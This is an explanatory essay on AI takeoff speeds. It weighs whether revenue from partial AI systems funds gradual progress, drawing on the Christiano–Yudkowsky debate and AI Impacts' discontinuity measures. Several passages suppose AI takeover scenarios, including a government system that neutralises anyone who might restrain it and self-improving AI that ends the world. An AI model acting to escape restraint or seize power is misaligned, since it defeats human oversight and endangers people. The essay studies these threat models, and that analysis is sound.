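# Do profitable intermediate AI products keep capability progress gradual?

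## What the question is and the terms it uses

Researchers who forecast AI progress disagree about whether machines will come to match people at most cognitive work through many small steps or one large one. One economic argument for small steps is that companies already sell AI systems that fall well short of people at most tasks, and if each system earns enough to fund a slightly better one, there is little room for a sudden jump far beyond earlier systems. Critics reply that weak systems may be worth little until the last missing pieces are added, or that even if weak systems sell well, their sales don't indicate how large the last step will be.

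Suppose a laboratory can sell a system that does a tenth of a programmer's work. The question is whether this makes a sudden jump to a system that does all of the work less likely. Someone who answers yes expects the laboratory and its rivals to profit from systems that do two tenths of the work, then three, so that the first system to do all of it replaces one that already did nearly all of it. Someone who answers no can agree that the first system sells well but doubt that the other nine tenths will be automated gradually.

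"A tenth of a programmer's work" is ambiguous. The system might do one task in ten from start to finish, so an employer can hand over those tasks and pay for fewer hours. Or it might do the first tenth of every task and leave a programmer to read and correct that part and finish the rest. This could save no time, so it isn't obvious why anyone would buy the system.

An intermediate product is an AI system that a company sells or uses for profit even though it falls well short of doing everything a person can do. Full generality is the ability to do practically all the cognitive work people do. The smoothing argument is that profits from intermediate products draw effort into every partial advance, which keeps the steps in capability small.

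The answer matters mostly for how people should prepare. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of the arguments by the small research group AI Impacts, says that a large jump is arguably required for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead nobody else can contest) or for a great deal to depend on a single deployment. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with full generality.) *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that if progress is gradual, people can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and involve governments while there is time. If progress is sudden, researchers have to finish the safety work beforehand, without trial and error.

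### Capability, value, revenue and release

People who argue about AI products often confuse capability, value, revenue and release date. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it. Value is what users gain from the system, before subtracting what they pay for it. Revenue is the part of that gain the developer receives. The release date is the day customers can first use the system, which may be long after the developer has it working.

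Each can change without the others. Suppose a laboratory sells its assistant to a firm of a hundred programmers for a flat monthly fee. In March a training run produces a model that does a fifth of a programmer's work instead of a tenth, and the laboratory keeps it in-house for testing. Capability has doubled, but the firm gets the same help and pays the same fee. In April the firm reorganises its code reviews so that its staff can use the old model on more jobs. The hours it saves go up by half, with no change in the model, the fee or the release plans. In May a rival cuts its prices and the laboratory halves its fee, so its revenue from the firm halves, although the programmers get the same help as before. In June the laboratory's lawyers ask for more time, and the launch of the new model slips from July to October. The delay doesn't change the model's capability, the firm's savings or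 its fee.

A delayed launch matters to outsiders who measure progress, because they usually see a model only when it is released. If a laboratory improves a model steadily for a year and releases it once, a chart of released models shows a sudden jump that doesn't appear in the laboratory's own records.

Value is the hardest of the four to observe. Epoch AI (2025), a research institute that compiles statistics on the industry, keeps separate series for the revenue, funding, staff, usage and computing expenditure of the leading companies. Usage is the closest of these to value, but it is only a rough proxy, because an hour with an assistant may save a programmer a day of work or be wasted.

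A revenue run rate is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a laboratory that earned $100 million last month has a run rate of $1.2 billion even if it earned only $600 million over the past year. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the computing used to serve paying customers. A model generation is a developer's flagship model from its release until the next flagship replaces it.

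Analysts do not always subtract the same costs when they calculate a margin. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) asked whether AI models cover their costs, using OpenAI's GPT-5 as their case. Five weeks after publishing, they raised their estimate of the cost of running the model and removed free users' computing from their figure for sales and marketing. A margin that leaves out the cost of free users' computing will be higher than one that subtracts it, and two published margins for the same company may differ for this reason alone.

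### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts says that a discontinuity has occurred when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. The group sizes it by the years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation, which comes to this:

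size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years elapsed

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The rise of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a measure has grown by a steady percentage, the extrapolation is exponential and the same calculation works on logarithms. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. It adds the word "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend, since a departure from an irregular trend is not very surprising.

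Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, AI Impacts records no discontinuity if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once. Likewise, a laboratory that holds a model back for a year and then releases it has not produced a discontinuity if the model is only a year's progress better than the last one.

Applied to the programmer, the formula gives an awkward result. Suppose the share of the work that the best system can do has risen by a tenth a year, the last release did a tenth, and the next, a year later, does all of it. The gain of nine tenths equals nine years of progress. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of eight years, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year bar, though most programmers would surely call it sudden. The group set that bar for a study of ships, bridges and explosives, where trends run for decades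 or centuries. Many measures of AI are only a few years old, and for them the size of a discontinuity in years is more useful than the label. In AI Impacts' modest example from computer chess, a 2007 advance represented a bit over five years of progress at previous rates.

AI progress can be continuous and still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress the post discusses, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. On that forecast, laboratories would pass through every intermediate product but have very little time to sell each one.

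Whether progress counts as gradual also depends on the measure. AI Impacts lists eight for the cotton gin alone, including output per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, output per worker per day among actual users, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of gins in existence. The case studies in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) include several technologies that jumped on one measure but not, or not clearly, on another. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but weak evidence suggests they brought no clear gain in cost-effectiveness. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was a jump of 10 to 25 years in pounds ginned per person per day, but AI Impacts tentatively doubts that it was a large jump in cost. So a claim that an AI model "was a discontinuity"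 is incomplete without a named measure, and a jump in a test score is compatible with smooth growth in what users gain.

To estimate how common jumps are, AI Impacts looked at 38 trends and found ten events that produced a robust discontinuity, equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, on at least one measure. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat the frequency they found as a loose upper bound.

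They also leave out measures that start from zero. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress but is trivial. The number of machines that can do all of a programmer's work will likewise go from none to one on a particular day, however gradual the progress before it. AI Impacts considers the worry that AGI might start high on some new measure that matters, and answers that anything so important would also show up on older, broader measures, such as the ability to turn resources into financial profit. That answer is plausible, but it depends on someone having tracked the broad measure closely enough to notice a change in its trend, and the group concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

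### The four links

The smoothing argument is a chain, and it needs every link:

1. Partial capability is valuable: a system that does part of a job is worth paying for.
2. The developer can capture a good share of that value as revenue.
3. The captured value, or the expectation of it, pays for the next advance.
4. Because somebody has paid for each advance in turn, no large gap remains for a single project to cross at once.

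AI Impacts raises the possibility that AGI development will pass through precursors nobody can use, much as half of a word processor is no help to a typist. An assistant that does only the first tenth of every task would be one such precursor. Progress in the laboratory might then be steady, but customers would see nothing worth buying until late in development.

A developer may capture little of the value its product creates, even when that value is large. In the example of the hundred programmers, a rival's price cut halved the laboratory's revenue but did not change the firm's savings. If competition regularly has this effect, the profits from intermediate products go to users, and developers have to fund the next system from other sources.

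Whether sales can pay for the next model depends on the company's gross margin and how fast it is growing. A forum post, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, works through the arithmetic. At a gross margin of 50%, a company can use half of its computing capacity to serve customers, and their payments also cover the other half, which it can use for research and for training next year's model. But suppose the company will need three times as much capacity next year, and wants to use as much for research now as it will use for customers then. Research alone would take half of next year's capacity, which is one and a half times everything the company has today. Somebody other than today's customers has to cover the shortfall.

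The wording "or the expectation of it" lets investors do this without breaking the chain, but what they expect matters a good deal. The smoothing argument holds if they are paying for next year's slightly better assistant. If they are paying for a chance at full generality, they would invest whether or not the assistant sold, so the intermediate product no longer explains the investment.

Money cannot guarantee the last link. Developers may fund every advance they can think of and still find that one of them, perhaps a single simple idea, improves capability far more than the rest. A broken link would defeat only this argument for gradual progress, because capability might still rise smoothly for reasons unrelated to sales, such as a steady increase in the computing power that developers use.

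The evidence up to late 2026 bears on each link separately. The revenue from successive model generations and what happened to coding assistants test whether partial capability is valuable and whether developers capture the value. The laboratories' financial accounts and choice of research test whether sales pay for the next advance and steer it. The measured size of the steps between models, including unreleased ones, tests the claim that no large gap remains.

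### The debate since 2008

The dispute predates nearly all of the products in question. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog over whether a generally intelligent machine could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Their posts make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. By December he was contrasting such stories with a community of AI developers "with real customers" who compete for market share. On 24 February 2018 Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced AI Impacts' collection of arguments about sudden progress, partly because so much of the evidence was in private conversations. She remarked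 that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had had basically the same idea at the same time. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), published that day, distinguished a "fast takeoff", a breakthrough within a small group, from a "slow takeoff", an acceleration spread across a large firm or the wider economy, and argued for the slow one. Astral Codex Ten describes Christiano as having inherited the gradualist position from Hanson, though Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In September 2021 Yudkowsky objected to the essay passage by passage in an online chat, and the two then argued directly, in part over whether coding assistants, then new, would improve smoothly or in jumps.

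## The case that each partial advance pays for the next

People who defend or attack the smoothing argument today mostly have in mind Paul Christiano's version, from *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay on his blog The Sideways View. Christiano argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will be able to build one that falls a little short. The lesser system would be worth almost as much, because it would produce almost as much economic growth and military power. Someone would therefore build and use it, and the better system would arrive in a world the lesser one had already changed.

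Hardly anyone disputes the first step, that weaker AI systems will come before stronger ones. In a September 2021 conversation, Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discussed how long a given AI system, left to work alone, would need to set off runaway self-improvement. Christiano thinks this time falls along a smooth curve, and his rough guess was that it halves every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so on that guess a system that needs two years would come about thirteen years before one that needs two hours. He also expects progress to accelerate once AI does most of the research, which would shorten the gap. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year system would come first. But he doubted that it would clearly come more than two years earlier, and if it didn't, its owners might not have time to do anything with it.

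So the dispute is mainly about the second step, and about how long a lesser system has to be useful. Christiano answers several objections in the same way. If critics say that AI will suddenly become able to improve itself, he replies that an AI that is mediocre at this will come before one that is great at it. If they say that very capable AI will spread through the economy much faster than today's AI, he replies that systems in between will spread at an intermediate speed. And if they say that output will leap when the last human leaves a process, he expects that the human will by then be adding only a little, so removing them will not remove a severe bottleneck.

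### Raising X, or half of X six months earlier

A passage in Christiano's essay, which he and Yudkowsky discussed in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), makes the argument in terms of money. Christiano claims that if someone can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone six months earlier to raise $X/2 and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because they would collect six months of enormous profits. He adds that a rival could also have spent less, earlier, to gain a fairly large military advantage and used it to take the later project's assets.

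As an invented example, suppose X is $10 billion, so the earlier system costs $5 billion. It has six months on sale before the stronger system takes its customers, so it must earn $5 billion in that time to repay its cost. Suppose it saves its customers $100 billion a year and the developer keeps a fifth of this. The developer then earns $10 billion in six months, which is twice what the earlier system cost and enough to pay for the stronger one. If the developer keeps only a twentieth, it earns $2.5 billion and loses half of what it spent. If the system saves customers only $10 billion a year, because it leaves the hardest part of every job undone, the developer would have to keep all of those savings to break even.

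The same reasoning applies to the system before that one, and so on back:

| Months before the $10 billion system | Cost of the system | Yearly profit rate that repays it in six months | Yearly profit rate that also pays for the next system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $0.625 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 18 | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 12 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
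| 6 | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

(In the last column, "also" means that the same earnings could be used either way. A system that earns twice its cost can repay its investors or fund a successor at double the price, but it cannot do both.)

The four earlier systems together cost $9.4 billion, slightly less than the final one, so nobody needs an extraordinary fortune to build the whole series. But profits have to double every six months to keep up with costs. This part of the argument can be checked against later sales figures.

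The profit rate needed also depends on how soon the stronger system arrives. If it came one month later instead of six, the $5 billion system would need to earn profits at a rate of $60 billion a year to repay its cost. Intermediate products are therefore a good source of funds when progress is moderate but a poor one when it is very fast. Christiano can answer that a system capable of transforming the world would earn far more than $60 billion a year. Perhaps it would, but the argument would then depend on the size of the profits instead of on having plenty of time to collect them.

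Yudkowsky objects that the passage assumes what the rest of the essay was meant to prove. If the technology, its effect on thinking ability and the outside world's response are all smooth, then of course a more primitive version of a world-changing system makes money. He allowed that somebody might earn a good deal from, say, a superhuman translator six months before the end, but considered this irrelevant to whether the end would come suddenly. His logic seems right, because the X/2 argument explains how smooth value would lead to smooth investment but gives no independent reason to believe that value is smooth.

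### Why design for usefulness matters

Christiano expects value to rise smoothly because developers want their systems to be useful and keep changing them until they are. He made this argument in reply to critics who cite human evolution, in which a modest change from a chimpanzee-like ancestor brought an enormous gain in power.

Christiano argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that were good at surviving and breeding. It did not favour them for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, except where those abilities helped them survive and breed. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better inventors could therefore go unused for a very long time. When selection finally reached such changes, inventiveness rose quickly, although fitness, which selection optimises, had been changing gradually all along. Christiano generalises that a process moves smoothly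 on the measure it optimises and can move very fast on every other measure. AI developers optimise for usefulness, so usefulness should change smoothly.

Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical firm that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally creates one, sales jump overnight from almost nothing to millions of units. The jump is possible only because nobody had cared about revenue for years, though an outsider might mistake it for a great breakthrough. AI companies do care about revenue, so they have probably already made any trivial change that would make a product ten times better.

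A commenter on *continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that even if people were as "dumb" at optimising as evolution, progress would still be continuous as long as they kept judging AI systems by how useful they were.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to what he calls universality, the ability of a system to keep learning until it can do practically anything. If universality is extremely helpful, designers will want it as soon as they can get it, even if the system is slower or more expensive. The first universal systems would then be weak, and their arrival would not be very dramatic. This argument responds to a critic who might picture AI as a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks until one day it vanishes and the system becomes universal.

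He also tries to use probability to limit how much anyone can learn from the human case. Call p the chance, judged before looking at chimpanzees, that selection for other things would produce such a leap even if intelligence is an ordinary technology. The leap we observe then has a probability of at least p if intelligence is ordinary, and of at most 1 if it is special. By Bayes' rule, seeing the leap can multiply the odds that intelligence is special by no more than 1/p. For someone who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the odds can rise to at most 1 to 2 (33%) if p is a half, and 10 to 4 (71%) if p is a tenth. How strong this reply is therefore depends on how plausible the story about selection was beforehand, and Yudkowsky responded that theories which explain away awkward cases often have low prior probabilities.

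Even if one accepts Christiano's account of evolution, it leaves a gap in the argument. Developers can choose only among designs they know how to build. If some designs have shallow abilities and others have fully general ones, with nothing in between, developers can't build a useful intermediate product, however much they want one. Their desire for useful products ensures that they don't neglect easy gains for years, but whether those gains come in small pieces depends on the technology.

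### Where little money has been spent

Technologies do sometimes jump, and in 2021 Christiano said he expects this in fields where people have spent little, because neglected things are easier to improve than well-funded ones. He also predicted that people will spend enormous sums on the technologies relevant to powerful AI well before it arrives. He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach something more like trillions. A newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already found the easy improvements.

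Christiano's main example is the board game Go. Before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Go programs were a minor pursuit, often written by a single programmer. Christiano and colleagues tried to measure the jump using DeepMind's own figures, which put its later program AlphaZero about 3,200 Elo points above the best system of 2012 (Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins). Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so AlphaZero made sixteen years of progress in five and arrived eleven years early. AI Impacts uses the same subtraction to measure discontinuities. Christiano lowered the figure to about ten years to account for extra hardware and for ratings he thought were inflated. This is a large concession, because he had started the conversation at five or six years and AI Impacts calls a discontinuity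 substantial once it reaches ten. He attributes the jump to a large laboratory entering a field that had received almost no investment.

Nuclear weapons fit the explanation less well. Christiano calls them the outer limit of what he finds plausible for AI, and thinks it no coincidence that the bomb came from the country that spent the most on weapons. By his rough figures, the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of the total. The bomb came from a neglected field if the field is fission, which had received very little money until shortly before, but not if the field is weapons.

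Yudkowsky argues that the decisive project can be small compared with total investment in its field. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a small effort next to all the spending on vehicles, as AlphaGo was next to the billions that companies were investing in better software. Similarly, the world might spend a trillion dollars on AI research while one laboratory spends $1 billion on the decisive prototype before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Christiano's claim offers protection only if the money goes to work close to the path that turns out to matter, which requires investors to know roughly where that path goes.

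Yudkowsky saw no reason to rely on the foresight of firms investing in early AI if even stock traders, who face few barriers to acting sooner, react late. His example was trading in shares of companies exposed to Evergrande, a Chinese property developer in financial trouble. He had read about Evergrande several weeks before the market fell sharply. Christiano replied that the market had drifted down by 2.5% over the two weeks before it dropped 1.5%, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. He made a better argument elsewhere in the conversation, saying that innovations usually start small, with little impact, and come to resemble an industry as they grow, with more money and a clearer roadmap. Early aeroplanes needed a lot of improvement before they mattered to anyone, which is also why so few people were working on them.

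### How long a developer waits between releases

Discussing coding assistants, Christiano said that usefulness would basically rise smoothly, with step sizes that depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. A small model with invented numbers, not taken from any of the writers discussed here, illustrates what goes into such decisions.

Suppose a laboratory's best system improves at a steady pace, and customers get the improvement only when the laboratory releases a new version. Each release costs F, whatever its size, for testing, legal work, marketing and moving customers over. Holding back a year's worth of progress forgoes k of yearly revenue. If the laboratory releases every T years, it pays for 1/T releases a year, at a cost of F/T. Right after a release it is holding nothing back, and just before the next one it is holding back T years of progress. On average it holds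 back T/2, and so loses kT/2 a year. The total yearly cost is

C(T) = F/T + kT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and raise the second. Setting the derivative, −F/T² + k/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2F/k)

A shopkeeper who is deciding how often to reorder stock faces the same trade-off and gets a formula of the same form.

| Cost of a release, F | Yearly revenue forgone per year of unreleased progress, k | Cheapest interval, T | Yearly cost at that interval |
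|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $4 billion | 6 months | $2 billion |
| $2 billion | $4 billion | 12 months | $4 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $16 billion | 3 months | $4 billion |
| $0.5 billion | 0 | no release | 0 |

Because of the square root, F has to quadruple to double the interval, and k has to quadruple to halve it. Small mistakes in the interval also cost little. In the first row, a laboratory that releases every three months or every twelve pays $2.5 billion a year instead of $2 billion. A developer could easily vary its schedule by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to capability, so Christiano's word "arbitrary" is fair.

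The quantity k combines two of the conditions for the smoothing argument. It is large if a year's progress is worth a lot to customers and the developer can charge for it. If partial progress is worth nothing, or if rivals force the price down to cost, k is zero and the developer has no commercial reason to release anything until it has a different kind of product to sell. Customers would then see no releases for years, followed by one very large advance.

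When k is positive, customers see capability rise in steps, but each step includes only the progress made since the last one, so none is a discontinuity.

The model can't be used to predict the size of advances inside the laboratory, because it assumes that they arrive at a steady pace. Suppose instead that researchers hit on an idea worth five years of ordinary progress. With k at $4 billion, waiting would cost $20 billion a year, far more than the half billion for a release, so the laboratory would release at once and customers would get a five-year jump. Commercial pressure would only make the jump reach them sooner. Yudkowsky expects prototypes to be much more advanced than anything companies can sell. In the model, that would correspond to a very large F, perhaps because of regulators.

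The model also treats k as fixed. If each year of progress is worth more than the last, the intervals should shorten over time. The model ignores competitors too, and a laboratory that waits while a competitor releases may lose existing customers, which would raise k.

### The forecast about world output

Christiano made his view testable by stating it in terms of world economic output. He predicts that output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and that it will likewise double over eight years before it doubles over two. AI Impacts generalizes this into a rule that can be compared with history: whenever the economy has doubled in n years, it should already have completed a doubling in 4n years or less.

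Output now doubles about every 25 years. The doubling times correspond to these steady growth rates:

| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

If world output first doubled within a single year in 2040, the forecast would require it to have at least doubled over some four-year period ending by the end of 2039. The world economy would be very strange, but people would have had four years of growth averaging around 19% a year in which to notice the change. On the opposing view, as Christiano described it, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without spending time at 30%.

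Yudkowsky did not accept the description. He expects ordinary growth to continue until a powerful AI kills everyone, with no interval of 3,000% growth first. He expects this in large part because he thinks governments can delay the wide use of a new technology for years, so output may stay on trend whatever happens in the laboratories. This makes the forecast an awkward test of the smoothing argument. The forecast would fail if capability advanced in small, profitable steps while housing law, licensing and slow procurement kept growth below 19%. It could also come true even if the smoothing argument is wrong. In a case Yudkowsky sketched, a fairly crude AI persuades voters to open borders and allow more building, output doubles in four years, and someone then builds a far more capable system by a different route.

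When Astral Codex Ten published its summary, forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's version a 69% chance, down about four points since the debate. Christiano proposed a test that might come sooner, a single year of 10% growth in world output. He thought this was very likely to happen before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late to help. Yudkowsky said that 10% growth clearly due to widespread AI would look to him like the beginning of Christiano's story.

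Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy forecasts the time between AI that can do 20% of the work and AI that can do all of it. He first estimates how much more "effective compute", a measure combining the quantity of computing with the quality of the algorithms, a developer needs to train the second system. This estimate puts a number on "slightly worse". He defines the start and end points by the tasks AI could do, rather than by output, so slow adoption does not distort them.

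### What has to hold, and what would count against it

The argument has four conditions. Three are the links already described: value, capture and funding. The fourth is that several developers are spending money near every promising route. Without it, the last link, that no large gap remains, does not follow.

| Condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Value | Test results improve over several generations but buyers stay away, or a product with no weaker forerunner suddenly earns a fortune |
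| Capture | Customers save more and more, but price cuts keep each generation's earnings below its cost |
| Funding | Investors pay for a chance at full generality whether or not products sell |
| Rivals | An important advance comes from a line of work that hardly anyone else was funding, and others need years to match it |

In 2021, Christiano said he would be surprised if $X of research produced something worth much more than $X, though a tenfold return in a case picked for its success would not surprise him. He also thought that if a world-ending system could come out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should come out of nowhere too. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the industry went from spending $100 billion on research over its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year, because a sudden tenfold increase could pay for a large jump by itself.

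The conditions on capture and rivals conflict. Take the $5 billion system from the earlier example, which saves its customers $100 billion a year. A sole seller that keeps a fifth of the savings earns $10 billion in six months, twice what it spent. Suppose instead that a second developer spends $5 billion on an equally good system, and competition cuts the sellers' combined share to 8%. They earn $2 billion each in six months, and both lose money. The competition that makes it unlikely for anyone to get far ahead also removes the profits that were supposed to pay for the next step. Yudkowsky raised a similar point about coding assistants, noting that competing developers might earn much less than the value they produce. Investors would then have to bear the losses for the sake of later products.

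Christiano himself pointed out another way the argument could fail. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the systems can do, and then one day start doing so. Unused ability would have built up in the meantime, much as in his account of the chimpanzees.

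## The case that most of the value arrives near full generality

Critics of the smoothing argument take one of two easily confused positions. The strong version is that intermediate products earn little. A system that does nine tenths of a programmer's work would sell for almost nothing, and the money would come only with the last tenth. The weak version is that such a system may earn a fortune, but the next one will still be far more capable than anyone could have predicted from earlier systems. Large sales of intermediate systems would refute the strong version but would be little evidence against the weak one, which is consistent with years of rising revenue before the jump.

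Yudkowsky has given reasons for both. In their 2021 conversation, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if, ten years on, AI was a pretty big deal but nobody had built AGI. Yudkowsky said it would surprise him only mildly, and listed what people might see by then, including self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry. So he does not fully hold the strong version. But most of his examples are things that had little effect until they were complete.

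### A precursor with 95% of the technology

The second step of Christiano's argument is that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky calls this step massively invalid, saying that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the impact.

His main example is chimpanzees. He estimates that they have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet no chimpanzee has got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions a year before it. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

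The example that makes the mechanism clearest is the first nuclear reactor, the pile that physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An almost-critical pile did exist before the critical one, Yudkowsky says, about an hour before. Let k be the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces on average. If k is below 1, a single starting neutron produces a chain that dies out, and the total number of neutrons in it is

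1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.95 the total is 20, and with k at 0.999 it is 1,000. At 1 it grows without limit. Two piles with k at 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly identical in their engineering, but after 10,000 rounds the first has about one neutron left for every 22,000 it started with, and the second has about 22,000 times as many as it started with.

Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI may behave like this, with k standing for the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Christiano disagrees about how fast AI would be improving at the threshold. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are and AI systems take something like a year to become twice as useful. He sees no reason for this to wait until they take ten seconds. The pile gives him some support. Its power output changed abruptly at the threshold, but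 a physicist who recorded the total beforehand could have plotted its reciprocal, 1 − k, and watched it fall gradually to zero.

The other examples vary in strength. Amazon's market value reflects what one company kept after beating its rivals, and customers can gain steadily from an industry even if a single firm ends up with nearly all the profit. Yudkowsky concedes that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to a final technology. On chimpanzees, Christiano answered that evolution never selected for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that the case still shows something about the range of possible designs. Natural selection added a modest number of genes to something like a chimpanzee and opened up a great many new abilities at once, so a small change with that effect must exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. This seems right, but it does not establish that AI developers will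 find the equivalent change before they have sold many shallower systems. Yudkowsky also allowed that gradient descent, the training method behind current AI, may follow a smoother path than evolution did.

His other reason for expecting small earnings is regulation. He argues that the economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. An online currency 10% better than e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been worthless because e-gold was already illegal, so the successful product had to be Bitcoin. Likewise, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but must then wait for permission to sell it. If approval takes a year, an AI that cuts the design time to an hour shortens the whole process by about a quarter of one per cent.

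Christiano replied that he thought somebody would be free to improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers and everything else that goes into data centres. Some jurisdictions may refuse to build, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He also thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars of yearly revenue just by taking over money that companies already spend on technical research. Companies don't need a regulator's approval to redirect that money, and Yudkowsky agreed that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would bet on a relatively unregulated business such as coding assistants. So Yudkowsky's regulatory argument is good for medicine and housing but rather weak for software, where AI companies started.

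### Large sales and a jump anyway

Yudkowsky's central argument for the weak version is that prototypes are far ahead of anything a company can sell. He expects the first very powerful system to come from a research project that sets out to build AGI, and to exist as a prototype while the products on the market remain much cruder. The nearest present-day parallel is models that laboratories finish but withhold from sale. In Yudkowsky's example, a company builds a system that could drive a car perfectly, but the system ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car for sale. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would probably already be on the roads by then, so what matters is whether a company can send the improvement to cars that people own.

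They also disagreed about whether a leading AI project is likely to be missing a crucial technique. Yudkowsky pictured an AI system that does not work at all until somebody tells its builders the right way to train it. Christiano thought this happens to individual projects all the time but almost never to the leading ones, which have already collected the easy gains. Yudkowsky thought this answer assumed a world without secrets, which the investor Peter Thiel describes as important things that people could know but hardly anyone yet does. He was willing to discuss such a world, and compared it to chip manufacturing, where many firms make small improvements along a path everyone can see. But he pointed out that even there, rivals spending billions had not closed the lead of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

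Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has criticized a different part of the smoothing argument, its use of economic growth. He argues that anyone worried about AI should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. AI's abilities cause both that point and faster growth, but the two may depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays. Winning a political struggle might take one extremely capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run, but speeding up the world economy means replacing many workers with machines that cost less than they do, and then building the factories. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best systems off the market.

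His historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to 1760, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone who waited for the growth figures would have noticed the shift in power 150 years late.

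Kokotajlo also describes a case in which Christiano's forecast about output comes true, but only after the decisive moment has passed. A government gathers most of its country's computing power and trains a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise anyone who might restrain it. Output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano predicted. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano was not persuaded. He expected AI products to have far shorter development cycles than past technologies, so companies could deploy each one and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appeared.

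I think Kokotajlo's argument seriously weakens the case for using growth as a measure, but it weakens the case for revenue much less, because revenue responds to a new product within weeks.

Even if most of the value arrives near full generality, the systems sold before then could still earn a lot. Customers can pay for a coding assistant long before its effects show up in the national accounts.

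### Whether the view predicts anything

Christiano complained that the weak version implies strange events at the end and nothing unusual beforehand. By the end of the conversation, he concluded that Yudkowsky did not even predict that hugely profitable products would appear suddenly, since bureaucracy and general sluggishness would hold them back. Christiano could accept a disagreement with no observable consequences before the end, but he said that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim credit for predicting events well.

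He later put numbers on the complaint. Suppose someone who expects a late jump says only that AI's yearly revenue just before the jump could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold bands equally likely. On that view, the probability of revenue passing $1 billion without a jump is two thirds, because the jump would have to fall in one of the top four bands. On the gradual view, the probability is about one, so if revenue does pass $1 billion without a jump, the odds should shift towards the gradual view by a factor of 1.5.

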